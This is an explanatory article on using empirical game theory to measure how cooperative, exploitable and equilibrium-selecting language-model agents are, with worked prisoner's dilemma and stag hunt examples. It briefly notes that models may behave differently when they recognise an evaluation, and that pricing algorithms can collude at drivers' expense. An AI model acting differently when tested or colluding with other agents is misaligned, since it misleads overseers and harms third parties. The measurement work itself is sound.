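# Measuring the cooperative dispositions of AI agents with empirical games

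## The question and the game theory it needs

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a method for studying strategic situations too complicated to write down as equations. Researchers let software agents play one another in simulation, average what each agent earns against each combination of partners, and analyse the resulting table of payoffs as a game. Computer scientists first used the method on auctions and markets. Some now use it on language-model agents, each consisting of a language model with its prompt and settings. They want to measure how cooperative such an agent is, how far a partner can exploit it, and which outcome it settles on when a game has several stable ones.

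These questions arise in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives a low-stakes example in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The user gains a little, but if every assistant does the same, nobody can book a table.

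Measuring cooperation in such games is harder than measuring arithmetic skill, because what an agent does and what it earns both depend on its partners. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compared people and several language models under two conditions, one with the same partner throughout and one with shuffled partners. People cooperated in 56.1% of decisions with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled partners. Phi, a small model from Microsoft, cooperated in 28.0% with a fixed partner and 50.0% with shuffled partners. Whether people or Phi appear more cooperative therefore depends on how the experimenter assigns partners.

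The partner's strategy matters as much as its permanence. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book that reviews the earlier experiments, Llama 3 played uncooperatively unless its opponent always cooperated. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a game with the opposite pattern, in which the model's probability of defecting surged once it had worked out that its opponent always cooperated. We can therefore say how cooperative a model is only with respect to specified partners.

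### Best responses, equilibrium and regret

Game theory supplies the vocabulary for specifying them. A *player* is a decision-maker, a *strategy* is a complete rule for what the player will do, and a *payoff* is the number that records how well the player does, given everyone's strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the game looks like this, the row player's payoff coming first in each cell:

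| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *best response* is the strategy that earns the most against given partners. Defecting is always the best response here, because it earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Both players reason this way and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated.

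Players may also randomise by using a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each available strategy. Its payoff is the expected value. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability *p*. Cooperating then earns 3*p* on average, and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defecting earns 1 + *p* more, which is always positive, so in a single round defecting is better however likely the partner is to cooperate.

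A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. How far a combination falls short of equilibrium is its *regret*, which Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, define for player *i* in a way that comes to

$$R_i(x) = \max_{y \in S_i} u_i(y, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)$$

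Here *x* is the combination of all players' strategies, x_{−i} is the strategies of everyone except player *i*, u_i is player *i*'s payoff, and *y* is any strategy in S_i, the set available to player *i*. A player's regret is the most it could have earned against these partners minus what it did earn. Each player's regret is 5 − 3 = 2 at mutual cooperation and zero at mutual defection. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player's regret is zero. Estimated payoffs always carry some error, so analysts often settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player's regret exceeds some small ε.

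Regret concerns what a player could have gained by playing differently, while *exploitability* concerns what happens when the partner plays its best response. If an agent always cooperates, its partner's best response is to defect, which raises the partner's payoff from 3 to 5 and lowers the agent's from 3 to 0.

### Games with more than one equilibrium

The stag hunt poses a different problem. Two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. One possible set of payoffs is:

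| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each hunter's best response is to match the partner, since hunting stag with a stag hunter yields 4 rather than 3, and hunting hare with a hare hunter yields 3 rather than 0. Both matching outcomes are therefore equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter goes for the stag three times in four and has an expected payoff of only 3. Both players prefer the stag equilibrium, but hunting hare is safer, because hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner will do so with probability above 3/4. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare. Game theorists therefore call the hare equilibrium *risk-dominant*.

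The payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium the players reach, a problem called *equilibrium selection*. The outcome also depends on how the players came to play as they do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph on game theory and reinforcement learning, includes a theorem that noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in this game is both players hunting hare. A language model mostly did not acquire its habits by playing stag hunts repeatedly, so it may well behave differently.

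The two hunters agree on which outcome is better, but players often don't. In *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a variant of the board game Diplomacy built for testing language models, players prefer different efficient equilibria because two players border the same neutral province and only one can have it. If each holds out for their preferred equilibrium, they can end up with neither.

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma also creates several equilibria if nobody knows which round is the last. One strategy is to cooperate until the partner defects and then defect in every later round. If δ is the chance that another round follows, always cooperating with a player who uses this strategy earns 3/(1 − δ) in expectation. Defecting at once earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ is 1/2 or more. Two players who use this strategy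 are then in equilibrium and cooperate in every round, but two players who always defect are also in equilibrium.

If both players know which round is last, the argument fails. Defection is the best response in the last round, so cooperating in the round before it can't earn any later cooperation, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Experiments differ in what they tell the players about this. The prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) has the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and gives the number of rounds remaining. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, the games lasted thirty rounds, but the prompt mentioned only a good chance of another round. A single sentence in the prompt can therefore make two experiments with the same payoffs different games.

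### Dispositions, capabilities and who wants to measure them

A model might cooperate because it tends to, or because it failed to identify defection as the option with the higher payoff. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, distinguishes capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities or dispositions (what it tends to do). *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) instead counts both capabilities and propensities as dispositions in the philosophers' sense, like the fragility of a glass. On this account, a capability shows in how behaviour changes as a task gets harder, and a propensity in how behaviour changes as the incentives change.

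Their point about measurement matters more than the disagreement over words. Measuring a glass's fragility means finding the force at which it breaks. A cooperation rate averaged over whatever partners were available is more like a count of broken glasses with no record of how hard each was hit. A payoff table is somewhat better because it separates the results by partner, and an agent's incentives depend in large part on its partner.

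Cecilia Tilli warns in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that cooperation caused by strategic incompetence could give false reassurance. That worry looks weaker for recent models. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on four social dilemmas in *CoopEval*, and all six always defected when each game was played once with no supporting mechanism. When the researchers added mechanisms such as repetition or enforceable contracts, the models' written reasoning mostly appealed, at least in part, to self-interest and equilibrium play. These agents seem to understand the games. But a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which every model defects can't distinguish between their dispositions, so a useful test has to include situations in which competent agents might reasonably differ.

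A developer selling a purchasing agent could use such a test to check that the agent closes deals that benefit both sides without giving away the customer's money. The Foundation similarly distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, because few people would deploy an agent that always cooperates and is easy to exploit. Equilibrium selection also matters to the developer, since two well-meaning agents with incompatible conventions for splitting a surplus may fail to agree.

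Regulators have a somewhat different list. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, names "colluding" with other AI systems, mis-coordination and conflict among the propensities that can be sources of systemic risk. Collusion is a form of cooperation, so more cooperation is not always better. Hammond and colleagues describe the German petrol market, where stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017 and investigators found that adoption raised margins by 28% in duopolies. Two such algorithms might look highly cooperative in a payoff table because the game does not include the drivers who pay for the higher margins.

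### From bidding programs to language models

The method predates all of these agents. According to a history by Wellman and colleagues, Olivier Armantier and co-authors introduced the idea of a game over a deliberately restricted set of strategies in 2000, and William Walsh's 2001 dissertation estimated such a game by simulating bidding rules in a supply-chain auction. In 2002, Walsh and a group at IBM studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three rules of thumb, and argued explicitly for looking for equilibria in the simulated payoffs. Wellman's *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2006) presented the approach as a research programme, which his group at the University of Michigan pursued for two decades. Much of the group's material came from the Trading Agent Competition, a series of market games for which research teams wrote rival trading programs.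 *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* took entrants from 2005 and 2006, found a candidate equilibrium among the best of them, and used it as a fixed background population for comparing the 2006 agents, an early answer to the problem of choosing partners. DeepMind researchers then applied the method to agents that learn. In the meta-games of *α-Rank* (2019), each player's move is to choose a whole agent, such as one version of the Go program AlphaGo, to play on the player's behalf. Li and Wellman's *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared training algorithms for negotiation games in this way. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, replaced the algorithms with language models.

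### What a reliable measurement would need

An empirical game is a model of another game, and Wellman and colleagues acknowledge where the model can differ from the original. The payoffs are averages of noisy simulations, and language models add more noise because the same prompt can produce cooperation on one run and defection on the next. A measurement therefore has to be repeatable, meaning that another team that reruns the matches should reach the same verdict within a stated margin. The European Commission asks for this in its code and calls it reproducibility.

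The table also covers only a few of the strategies that agents could play, and the omissions can determine the result. If an analyst studies the repeated prisoner's dilemma with only two strategies, always cooperate and always defect, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. If the analyst adds a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects, and δ is at least 1/2, full cooperation also becomes an equilibrium, even though the original agents haven't changed. Regret has the same weakness because its formula takes a maximum over the strategies in the set, so it misses profitable deviations outside the set. A finding about an agent's disposition should hold when a plausible partner is added or removed.

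Finally, the simulator only approximates the real situation, so the results need to be informative about behaviour outside the test. The code calls this external validity and suggests that evaluators document how the test environment differs from the real one. Tilli doubts that classic games meet this standard with current language models. Rewording a game without changing its payoffs can change the models' choices, the games very likely appear in the training data, and a model that recognises an evaluation may behave differently in it. Running more matches would not fix these problems, because they would affect every match.

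## Turning matches between agents into a payoff table

Three small programs that play the prisoner's dilemma are enough to show how to turn matches into a payoff table. The programs make no random choices, so anyone can check their payoffs by hand.

The game lasts ten rounds, and both players know this. Each round has the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0). Program R plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's previous move. Program A always cooperates, and Program H always defects.

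The three programs form six pairings, counting each program's match against its own copy. R and A never defect first, so when they play each other or their own copies, both sides cooperate for all ten rounds and earn 3 a round. Two copies of H earn 1 each a round. When A meets H, A gets 0 and H gets 5 every round. When R meets H, R cooperates in the first round and H defects, so R gets 0 and H gets 5. R then copies the defection, and both earn 1 in each of the nine remaining rounds. R's total is 0 + 9 = 9, or 0.9 a round, and H's is 5 + 9 = 14, or 1.4 a round.

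| Row program's average payoff per round | Against R | Against A | Against H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** (tit-for-tat) | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| **A** (always cooperates) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **H** (always defects) | 1.4 | 5 | 1 |

Each cell holds only the row program's payoff. The column program's payoff is in the cell with the row and column swapped. For example, R earns 0.9 against H, and H earns 1.4 against R.

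Two of these entries depend on the length of the game. Over *T* rounds, R earns (*T* − 1)/*T* per round against H, and H earns (*T* + 4)/*T* against R, so in a hundred-round game the entries would be 0.99 and 1.04. H's single successful betrayal adds 0.4 a round to its score in a ten-round game but only 0.04 in a hundred-round game. Knowing which round is last would not change how these three programs play, because none of them counts rounds.

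The table is itself a meta-game, in which each player's only decision is which program to send.

### Specifying the game and the agents

Nearly every step is harder with language models, beginning with the rules. The analyst has to specify whatever the game leaves to chance, because the payoffs in the table are averages over those chance outcomes. Li and Wellman used a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide a pool of three kinds of goods. Each player has private values for the goods, scaled so that the whole pool is worth 10 to either of them, and the researchers drew the pools and values from a published database of 6,796 configurations. One version of the game allowed ten rounds of offers with no penalty for delay. A second allowed thirty, but each round carried a 12.5% chance that the talks would end, and a deal lost 6.5% of its value with every round. A team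 that drew values from another source or changed the penalty for delay would be estimating payoffs for a different game.

Recording expected payoffs can remove some of the chance from a payoff table. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied groups of six players who lose their savings with a known probability if they fail to raise enough money together. They recorded each player's expected payoff given the contributions, so the luck of the final lottery did not affect the table.

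Defining an agent means recording everything that could change its behaviour, including the exact model, the prompt, the sampling settings and what the agent can remember. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, entered Gemini 3 Flash as two separate agents, one with reasoning switched on and one without. Even models from the same family can behave very differently. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models play chicken, in which each player either dares or backs down and both do badly if both dare. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did.

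The prompt is also part of the agent. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) warns that a prompt praising defection as a strategy would probably bias the results heavily. The study piloted several wordings and kept the one that gave the most consistent behaviour. This is sensible, but a wording chosen for consistency may make a model seem more consistent than it would be under the prompts that users write.

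Some strategies are possible only if an agent remembers earlier rounds. Mammadli and colleagues ran repeated games but showed the models only the current round, which made every round an independent draw and simplified the statistics. An agent in that position couldn't play tit-for-tat, because it wouldn't know what its partner did in the previous round.

### Playing the matches and swapping the roles

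The agents then play every pairing, self-play included. The self-play matches aren't a formality, since copies of a popular model are likely to meet one another often. If agent *a* plays *K* matches against agent *b* and earns $v_k$ in the *k*-th of them, the estimated entry is the plain average:

$$\hat{u}(a,b) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

Researchers have chosen very different values of *K*. Li and Wellman, whose agents were small neural networks that took little compute to run, simulated 20,000 negotiations per entry. Mammadli and colleagues ran 300 games per match-up. Tewolde and colleagues repeated each combination three times and based their conclusions on totals over many games, because individual entries were too noisy. Researchers can also fill in a table from matches that somebody else has already run. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*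 (2026) did this for 13 language models with a collection of about 80,000 simulated games, taking the mean for each pair of models within each market.

In the prisoner's dilemma both players face the same choices, but many games have distinct roles, such as buyer and seller. An agent that always moved first would get credit for the advantage of moving first. The usual remedy is to assign the roles at random in every match, so that each agent's entry averages over the positions it might occupy. With two roles, the entry comes to

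$$u(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[u_1(a,b) + u_2(b,a)\right]$$

where $u_1(a,b)$ is what *a* earns in the first role with *b* in the second, and $u_2(b,a)$ is what *a* earns in the second role with *b* in the first. With *N* roles there are *N*! possible assignments, and the simulator draws one of them for each match. The table that results is *symmetric*: an agent's payoff depends on whom it plays and not on which seat it takes.

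Averaging each agent's payoffs over both roles can change the game substantially. Tewolde and colleagues included a trust game in which an investor decides whether to invest and a trustee decides whether to share the proceeds. If the investor invests, both earn 10 when the trustee shares, but the investor earns 0 and the trustee 20 when the trustee keeps everything. If the investor doesn't invest, the investor earns 6 and the trustee 2 when the trustee has chosen to share, and each earns 4 otherwise. Suppose agent X always invests and always shares, and agent Y never does either. When they play each other, X earns 0 as investor and 2 as trustee, for an average of 1, while Y earns 20 as trustee and 6 as investor, for an average of 13.

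| Average over both roles | Against X | Against Y |
|---|---|---|
| **X** (invests and shares) | 10 | 1 |
| **Y** (does neither) | 13 | 4 |

This table is a prisoner's dilemma, in which Y does better than X whatever the partner. But in the original game, an investor facing a trustee who shares earns more by investing (10) than by holding back (6). The games differ because each agent's behaviour is now fixed for both roles, and Y gains more as a trustee than it loses as an investor. If the population included an agent that invests but does not share, investing and sharing would no longer always go together.

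Someone who wants to know whether an agent is easier to exploit as a buyer than as a seller should therefore keep the roles separate. Li and Wellman note that their framework allows this. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), a study of pricing algorithms, samples a separate set of strategies for each firm whenever the two firms differ in costs or product quality.

Even when the roles are formally identical, an agent's position may affect how it plays. Huynh and colleagues seated each model's copies in one block and alternated the blocks between conditions, so every model occupied every seat equally often overall, but the seating was fixed within each condition. They acknowledge that this confounds the effect of the group's composition with the effect of seating.

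### From training algorithms to language models

Li and Wellman wanted to compare training algorithms rather than the individual negotiators they produce. An algorithm must be run to produce a negotiator, and two runs on the same game with different random seeds (the numbers that set off the computer's random choices) may produce agents with different conventions for making offers. A comparison based on one run of each algorithm would therefore partly measure the effect of the seeds.

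Their solution is to treat the algorithm together with its seeds as the strategy. Choosing an algorithm in the meta-game is like choosing a mixed strategy that picks one of its trained agents at random. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train agents with each algorithm, using several seeds.
2. For each algorithm, draw seeds at random from those available, allowing repeats, and mix the corresponding agents in equal parts.
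3. Estimate the symmetric payoff table over these mixtures.
4. Compute whatever statistics are of interest from the table.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and report how the statistics vary.

The researchers compared 17 algorithms, including three simple hand-written rules such as "Tough", which never accepts an offer. They used ten seeds for each algorithm, which gave 170 agents, and ran matches between every pair in advance so that the repetitions in step 5 needed no new matches. Each entry in the 17-by-17 table summarises a ten-by-ten block of results. In each diagonal block, ten of the hundred results come from matches between an agent and its exact copy. Only the other ninety, from matches between agents that the same algorithm trained separately, show whether those agents can work with each other.

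A language model and its prompt can take the place of the training algorithm. Smithline and colleagues describe their agents as meta-strategies that map a prompt about the bargaining scenario to a way of negotiating. In Mammadli and colleagues' account, the companies that deploy agents also play a meta-game, in which each company picks a model to negotiate for it, usually without seeing which model the other company picked.

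Unlike a trained agent, which researchers can store and replay 20,000 times, a language model that generates text afresh at each move gives them no fixed agent to replay, so every match is a new sample of what the model might do. This makes averaging simpler but makes it harder to tell whether a poor result came from an odd plan at the start or from bad luck later.

### Answering every move or writing a program once

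Most experiments still query the model at every move. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma of the same known length as the one above. Its prompt describes the payoffs in sentences, states there will be ten rounds with the same player, and gives the current round number. The models also play against scripted strategies, which follow the same rule against every model and so give a consistent basis for comparison. A ten-round match between two models takes twenty queries, and one six-player game in the study by Huynh and colleagues took sixty.

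The alternative is to have the model write a strategy once, as a program, and let the program play. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked each of three models to describe strategies in words and then translate them into Python. They collected 512 strategies for every combination of model, game and instruction (to be selfish or to look after the group), 9,216 in all. If a program crashed, the model tried again to code the same description. The researchers kept programs that ran but had strategic errors in their logic, because they considered these errors part of how the model really behaved.

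Programs take little compute to run once written, which allowed the team to simulate groups of up to 256. A developer can also read a program before deploying it. They can even test it exhaustively, which nobody can do with a model that responds to a conversation. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 sequences of partner moves that a program could have seen when it chooses, so a developer can feed it all of them and find out exactly when it defects.

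The programs do adapt during a game, since they take the history of play as input. R, for example, is a fixed program that treats A and H quite differently. But as Willis and colleagues note, a program stops adapting when play enters a situation that its conditions don't cover. A model that is queried every round could respond to something unexpected by changing its plan, but it could also lose track of the history. Willis and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes fail to recognise even an opponent that is mirroring their moves, and they chose programs partly to separate strategic reasoning from such errors.

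Having models write programs instead makes the results depend partly on coding ability. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, even after the researchers had removed comments and telltale class names. That is good, but a model could still write a program that doesn't carry out the strategy the model chose. In the paper's main experiments, each program could also read its opponent's source code before playing. The payoffs per round were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, but a program that can inspect its partner has options that R, A and H lack, so a table from those matches would describe a different game.

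The better design depends on what people will deploy. A table built from programs reflects a model's plans, and probably suits pricing software that runs unattended. In tests of an assistant that negotiates by email, the model should answer each message as it comes. Entries from the two kinds of experiment shouldn't go into the same table under the same name.

### What a single average leaves out

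The payoff table reduces a whole match to one number per player. Suppose that two agents cooperate for five rounds and then defect for five. Each earns (15 + 5)/10 = 2 a round. Two agents that defect for five rounds and then cooperate for five also earn 2 each. Cooperation broke down in the first pair and developed in the second. That difference is surely relevant to how cooperative the agents are, but the payoff table doesn't record it.

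Negotiations have the same problem. In the undiscounted version of Deal or No Deal, an agent could average 5 points by agreeing to a middling deal every time, or by taking the entire pool in half of its negotiations and reaching no deal in the rest. A customer who was happy with the first agent might be appalled by the second.

Wellman and colleagues list this flattening among the ways an empirical game departs from the original. The strategies in the simulator are sequences of conditional decisions, but the table represents each one as a single choice. As a result, some questions from game theory can't be answered from the table. One is whether an agent's threat to walk away is credible, meaning the agent would still benefit from carrying it out when the time came. Answering that requires payoffs for play from the middle of the negotiation onwards, and the table only has payoffs for play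 from the start.

The table also assumes that each payoff comes from a specific combination of agents. Tewolde and colleagues ran a version of their games in which players changed partners every round and could see one another's records. An agent's earnings then depended on a chain of past encounters, and the researchers concluded that they could not sensibly build a meta-game from the results. They reported average payoffs for this version and left out the game-theoretic measures.

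Researchers who keep the transcripts can recover most of the information lost by averaging the payoffs. For example, they can calculate the cooperation rate in each round or the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, and read these figures alongside the payoffs.

### Groups of more than two

The number of matches grows quickly once a game has more than two seats. If *m* agents are available for each of *n* seats, there are $m^n$ ways to fill them. In a symmetric game, though, it only matters how many seats each agent takes, and the number of distinct combinations is

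$$\binom{n+m-1}{n}$$

This is because each combination can be drawn as a row of *n* identical tokens, one for each seat, with *m* − 1 dividers separating the first agent's tokens from the second's, and so on. Each combination then corresponds to one choice of which of the *n* + *m* − 1 positions hold tokens. Two seats and three programs give 6 combinations, as in the table for R, A and H. Six seats and five models give 210 combinations, compared with 15,625 ordered arrangements. With ten models, there are 5,005 combinations.

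Huynh and colleagues tested 55 of the 210 possible ways to fill six seats with five models. Five of these were self-play, with one model in every seat. The other 50 paired two models, covering all ten pairs and all five ways to divide the seats between them. The 155 untested combinations all contain three or more models.

Whether that matters depends on the question. To check whether everybody using the same model is an equilibrium, an analyst needs the self-play payoff and the payoffs when a single seat switches to each of the four alternatives, all of which are among the 55. The 55 are also enough for Huynh and colleagues' evolutionary analysis, which assumes that new models arrive so rarely that no more than two are ever present together. They are not enough to evaluate a population split evenly between three models, because about 74% of the six-player groups drawn from it would contain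 all three, and the table has no payoffs for those groups.

For larger games, even the pairs require too much computation, so analysts use *player reduction*, which approximates a game with many players by a game with only a few. Wellman and colleagues describe several methods. In *hierarchical reduction*, each player in the small game controls an equal share of the seats in the full game. In *twins reduction*, there are two players, and each treats itself as one seat in the full game, with every other seat doing what the other player does.

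All of these methods assume that payoffs don't depend too delicately on exactly how many agents choose each strategy. One round of a game used by Willis and colleagues, with the group size set to six, shows what happens when they do. Each player either contributes or keeps 1 unit, and everybody receives 2 units if at least three players contribute. The two reductions turn it into these games:

| Row player's payoff | Hierarchical: other contributes | Hierarchical: other keeps | Twins: other contributes | Twins: other keeps |
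|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Keep** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the full game, nobody contributing is an equilibrium, because a lone contributor can't reach the threshold and would see their payoff drop from 1 to 0. Hierarchical reduction eliminates this equilibrium. A player who switches to contributing switches three seats at once, which meets the threshold and earns 2, so the group looks better protected against collapse than it is. Twins reduction keeps the equilibrium where nobody contributes but loses a better one, in which exactly three players contribute. This is an equilibrium in the full game because each contributor is needed to reach the threshold, but the twins version includes only groups with zero, one, five or six contributors.

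*Deviation-preserving reduction* extends the twins idea to more than two players. In a market of 216 traders reduced to six players, each player would control one trader and treat each of the other five players as representing 43 traders. According to Wellman and colleagues, this method has been reasonably accurate in a range of natural games, including financial markets of up to that size, although in the worst case its error has no limit. The method suits markets because one trader more or less seldom changes the price by much. It is less reliable in games with thresholds, which include many cooperation dilemmas. A sensible precaution is to use the reduced game only to find a candidate equilibrium, then simulate the full game to see what happens when one player departs from it.

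## Finding equilibria and ranking agents from the table

A payoff table shows how each agent does against each partner, but someone choosing an agent usually wants a ranking. Any ranking depends on which partners we assume the agents will meet. Here is the table for R (tit-for-tat), A (always cooperates) and H (always defects) again, with each row's average added.

| Row program's payoff | Against R | Against A | Against H | Row average |
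|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.30 |
| **A** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.00 |
| **H** | 1.4 | 5 | 1 | 2.47 |

### Averaging over every partner

The *uniform average* treats every agent in the table as an equally likely partner. It ranks the defector, H, first, entirely because of the 5 that H earns against A. Against a partner equally likely to be R or H, R earns 1.95 and H only 1.2. Some analysts leave out self-play, which widens H's lead to 3.20, against 1.95 for R and 1.50 for A, because it removes a payoff of 3 from the averages of R and A but only 1 from H's.

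The uniform average is easy to compute for any number of players, and an agent that does at least as well as another against every partner never ranks below it. But it assumes that all agents are equally common as partners, which is strange. A makes up a third of the partners however badly it does. If H were common, people would presumably stop deploying A, and H would then run out of agents to exploit. Li and Wellman likewise object that the uniform average treats all possible opponents as equally relevant.

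An analyst could instead rank agents by the lowest payoff they could get with any partner. That payoff is 1 for H, 0.9 for R and 0 for A, so H ranks first again. This method makes sense in a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In other games, as Wellman and colleagues point out, partners have their own interests and are unlikely to choose whatever hurts the agent most.

### Regret at an equilibrium

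Another option is to assume that the partners have chosen their strategies well. Patrick Jordan and colleagues did this in their 2007 study of the supply-chain trading competition. They measured each agent's regret, which is how far its payoff falls below that of the best response, against partners who play an equilibrium of the empirical game.

To apply this to R, A and H, we first need the equilibria. It is enough to consider *symmetric* equilibria, in which both players use the same mix, since nothing distinguishes the two players. Let *r*, *a* and *h* be the probabilities of R, A and H in the mix. The programs then earn

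$$u_R = 3r + 3a + 0.9h, \qquad u_A = 3r + 3a, \qquad u_H = 1.4r + 5a + h$$

R earns 0.9*h* more than A, so no equilibrium can contain both A and H. That leaves three cases:

- If everyone plays H, each player earns 1. Switching to R would yield 0.9 and switching to A would yield 0, so this is an equilibrium.
- If the mix contains R and H, they must earn the same, so 0.9 + 2.1*r* = 1 + 0.4*r*. This gives *r* = 1/17 and a payoff of about 1.02.
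- If the mix contains only R and A, or only R, everyone earns 3. H would earn 1.4 + 3.6*a*, which is no more than 3 as long as A's share is at most 4/9. Every such mix is an equilibrium.

The regrets depend heavily on which equilibrium the analyst uses:

| Equilibrium | Payoff | Regret of R | Regret of A | Regret of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All H | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| R 1/17, H 16/17 | 1.02 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
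| All R | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| R 5/9, A 4/9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who uses the first row would report a population of defectors in which unconditional cooperation does very badly, while one who uses the third row would report full cooperation, with the defector doing worst. Both have the same matches and table, and more matches would not show which was right. The rule for choosing between equilibria can therefore decide whether a population is reported as cooperative.

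Ranking agents by regret instead of uniform average also changes their order in practice. In the version of Li and Wellman's negotiation game with no penalty for delay, regularised Nash dynamics came third of 17 algorithms by regret but sixth by uniform average. An algorithm that searched ahead during play came eighth by regret but third by uniform average. Adding the penalty for delay did not change which four algorithms had the lowest regret, or their order. Li and Wellman conclude that regret is better at identifying robust algorithms, because success against weak opponents can inflate the uniform average.

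They add that an analyst who has reason to expect opponents with particular flaws should measure regret against those opponents instead. This seems important for language models, because a new purchasing agent will negotiate with whatever models other firms already use, and those firms may not have chosen well. If the analyst knows roughly how common each model is, measuring regret against that mix may be better than measuring it against any equilibrium.

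### Choosing a standard equilibrium

In 2018 David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging*, which in effect measures regret at the equilibrium with the highest *entropy*. The entropy of a mix is −Σσ log σ, where the sum runs over the strategies' probabilities σ. It is zero when one strategy has all the probability and highest when every strategy has an equal share. Choosing a mix with many strategies is meant to reward agents that cope with a wide range of rational opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues designed the method for zero-sum games, where every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff. Payoffs at the equilibria in the table above range from 1 to 3, so the choice of equilibrium matters much more.

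Finding the maximum-entropy equilibrium is hard in general but practical for two-player tables of modest size. Li and Wellman use a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. They minimise Σσ log σ, which is the same as maximising entropy, under constraints that only an equilibrium satisfies. For every strategy *s*,

$$u_s = \sum_{t} \sigma(t)\,u(s,t), \qquad 0 \le u^* - u_s \le U b_s, \qquad 0 \le \sigma(s) \le 1 - b_s, \qquad b_s \in \{0,1\}$$

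and the probabilities must add up to 1. Here $u^*$ is the equilibrium payoff and *U* is the largest difference between any two payoffs in the table. The variable $b_s$ works as a switch. When it is 1, strategy *s* has probability zero and may earn less than $u^*$. When it is 0, the strategy may have positive probability but must earn exactly $u^*$. No strategy can ever earn more than $u^*$, so nobody gains by deviating. The logarithm makes the problem expensive to solve directly, so Li and Wellman replace its curve with short straight segments and accept a solution whose entropy is within 0.05 of the maximum.

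For R, A and H, the maximum-entropy equilibrium is the last row of the table of regrets, with R at 5/9 and A at 4/9. A two-way mix has more entropy the closer it is to an even split, and 4/9 is the largest share A can have without making H the best response. This mix has an entropy of 0.69, compared with 0.22 for the mix of R and H and zero for any single program.

At this point H also earns exactly 3, so all three programs have zero regret. Nash averaging therefore ranks unconditional defection level with tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, even though the population cooperates fully. The tie is also sensitive to small changes in the share of A. Any share between about 1/3 and 4/9 gives an entropy within 0.05 of the maximum, and over that range H's regret falls from about 0.4 to zero.

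The method also gives an odd result in the stag hunt, where the maximum-entropy equilibrium is the mixed one. Both strategies earn the same there, so both have zero regret, and regret can't be used to decide which one a player should choose. The calculation leaves out the two equilibria that people would want to distinguish, everyone hunting stag and everyone hunting hare.

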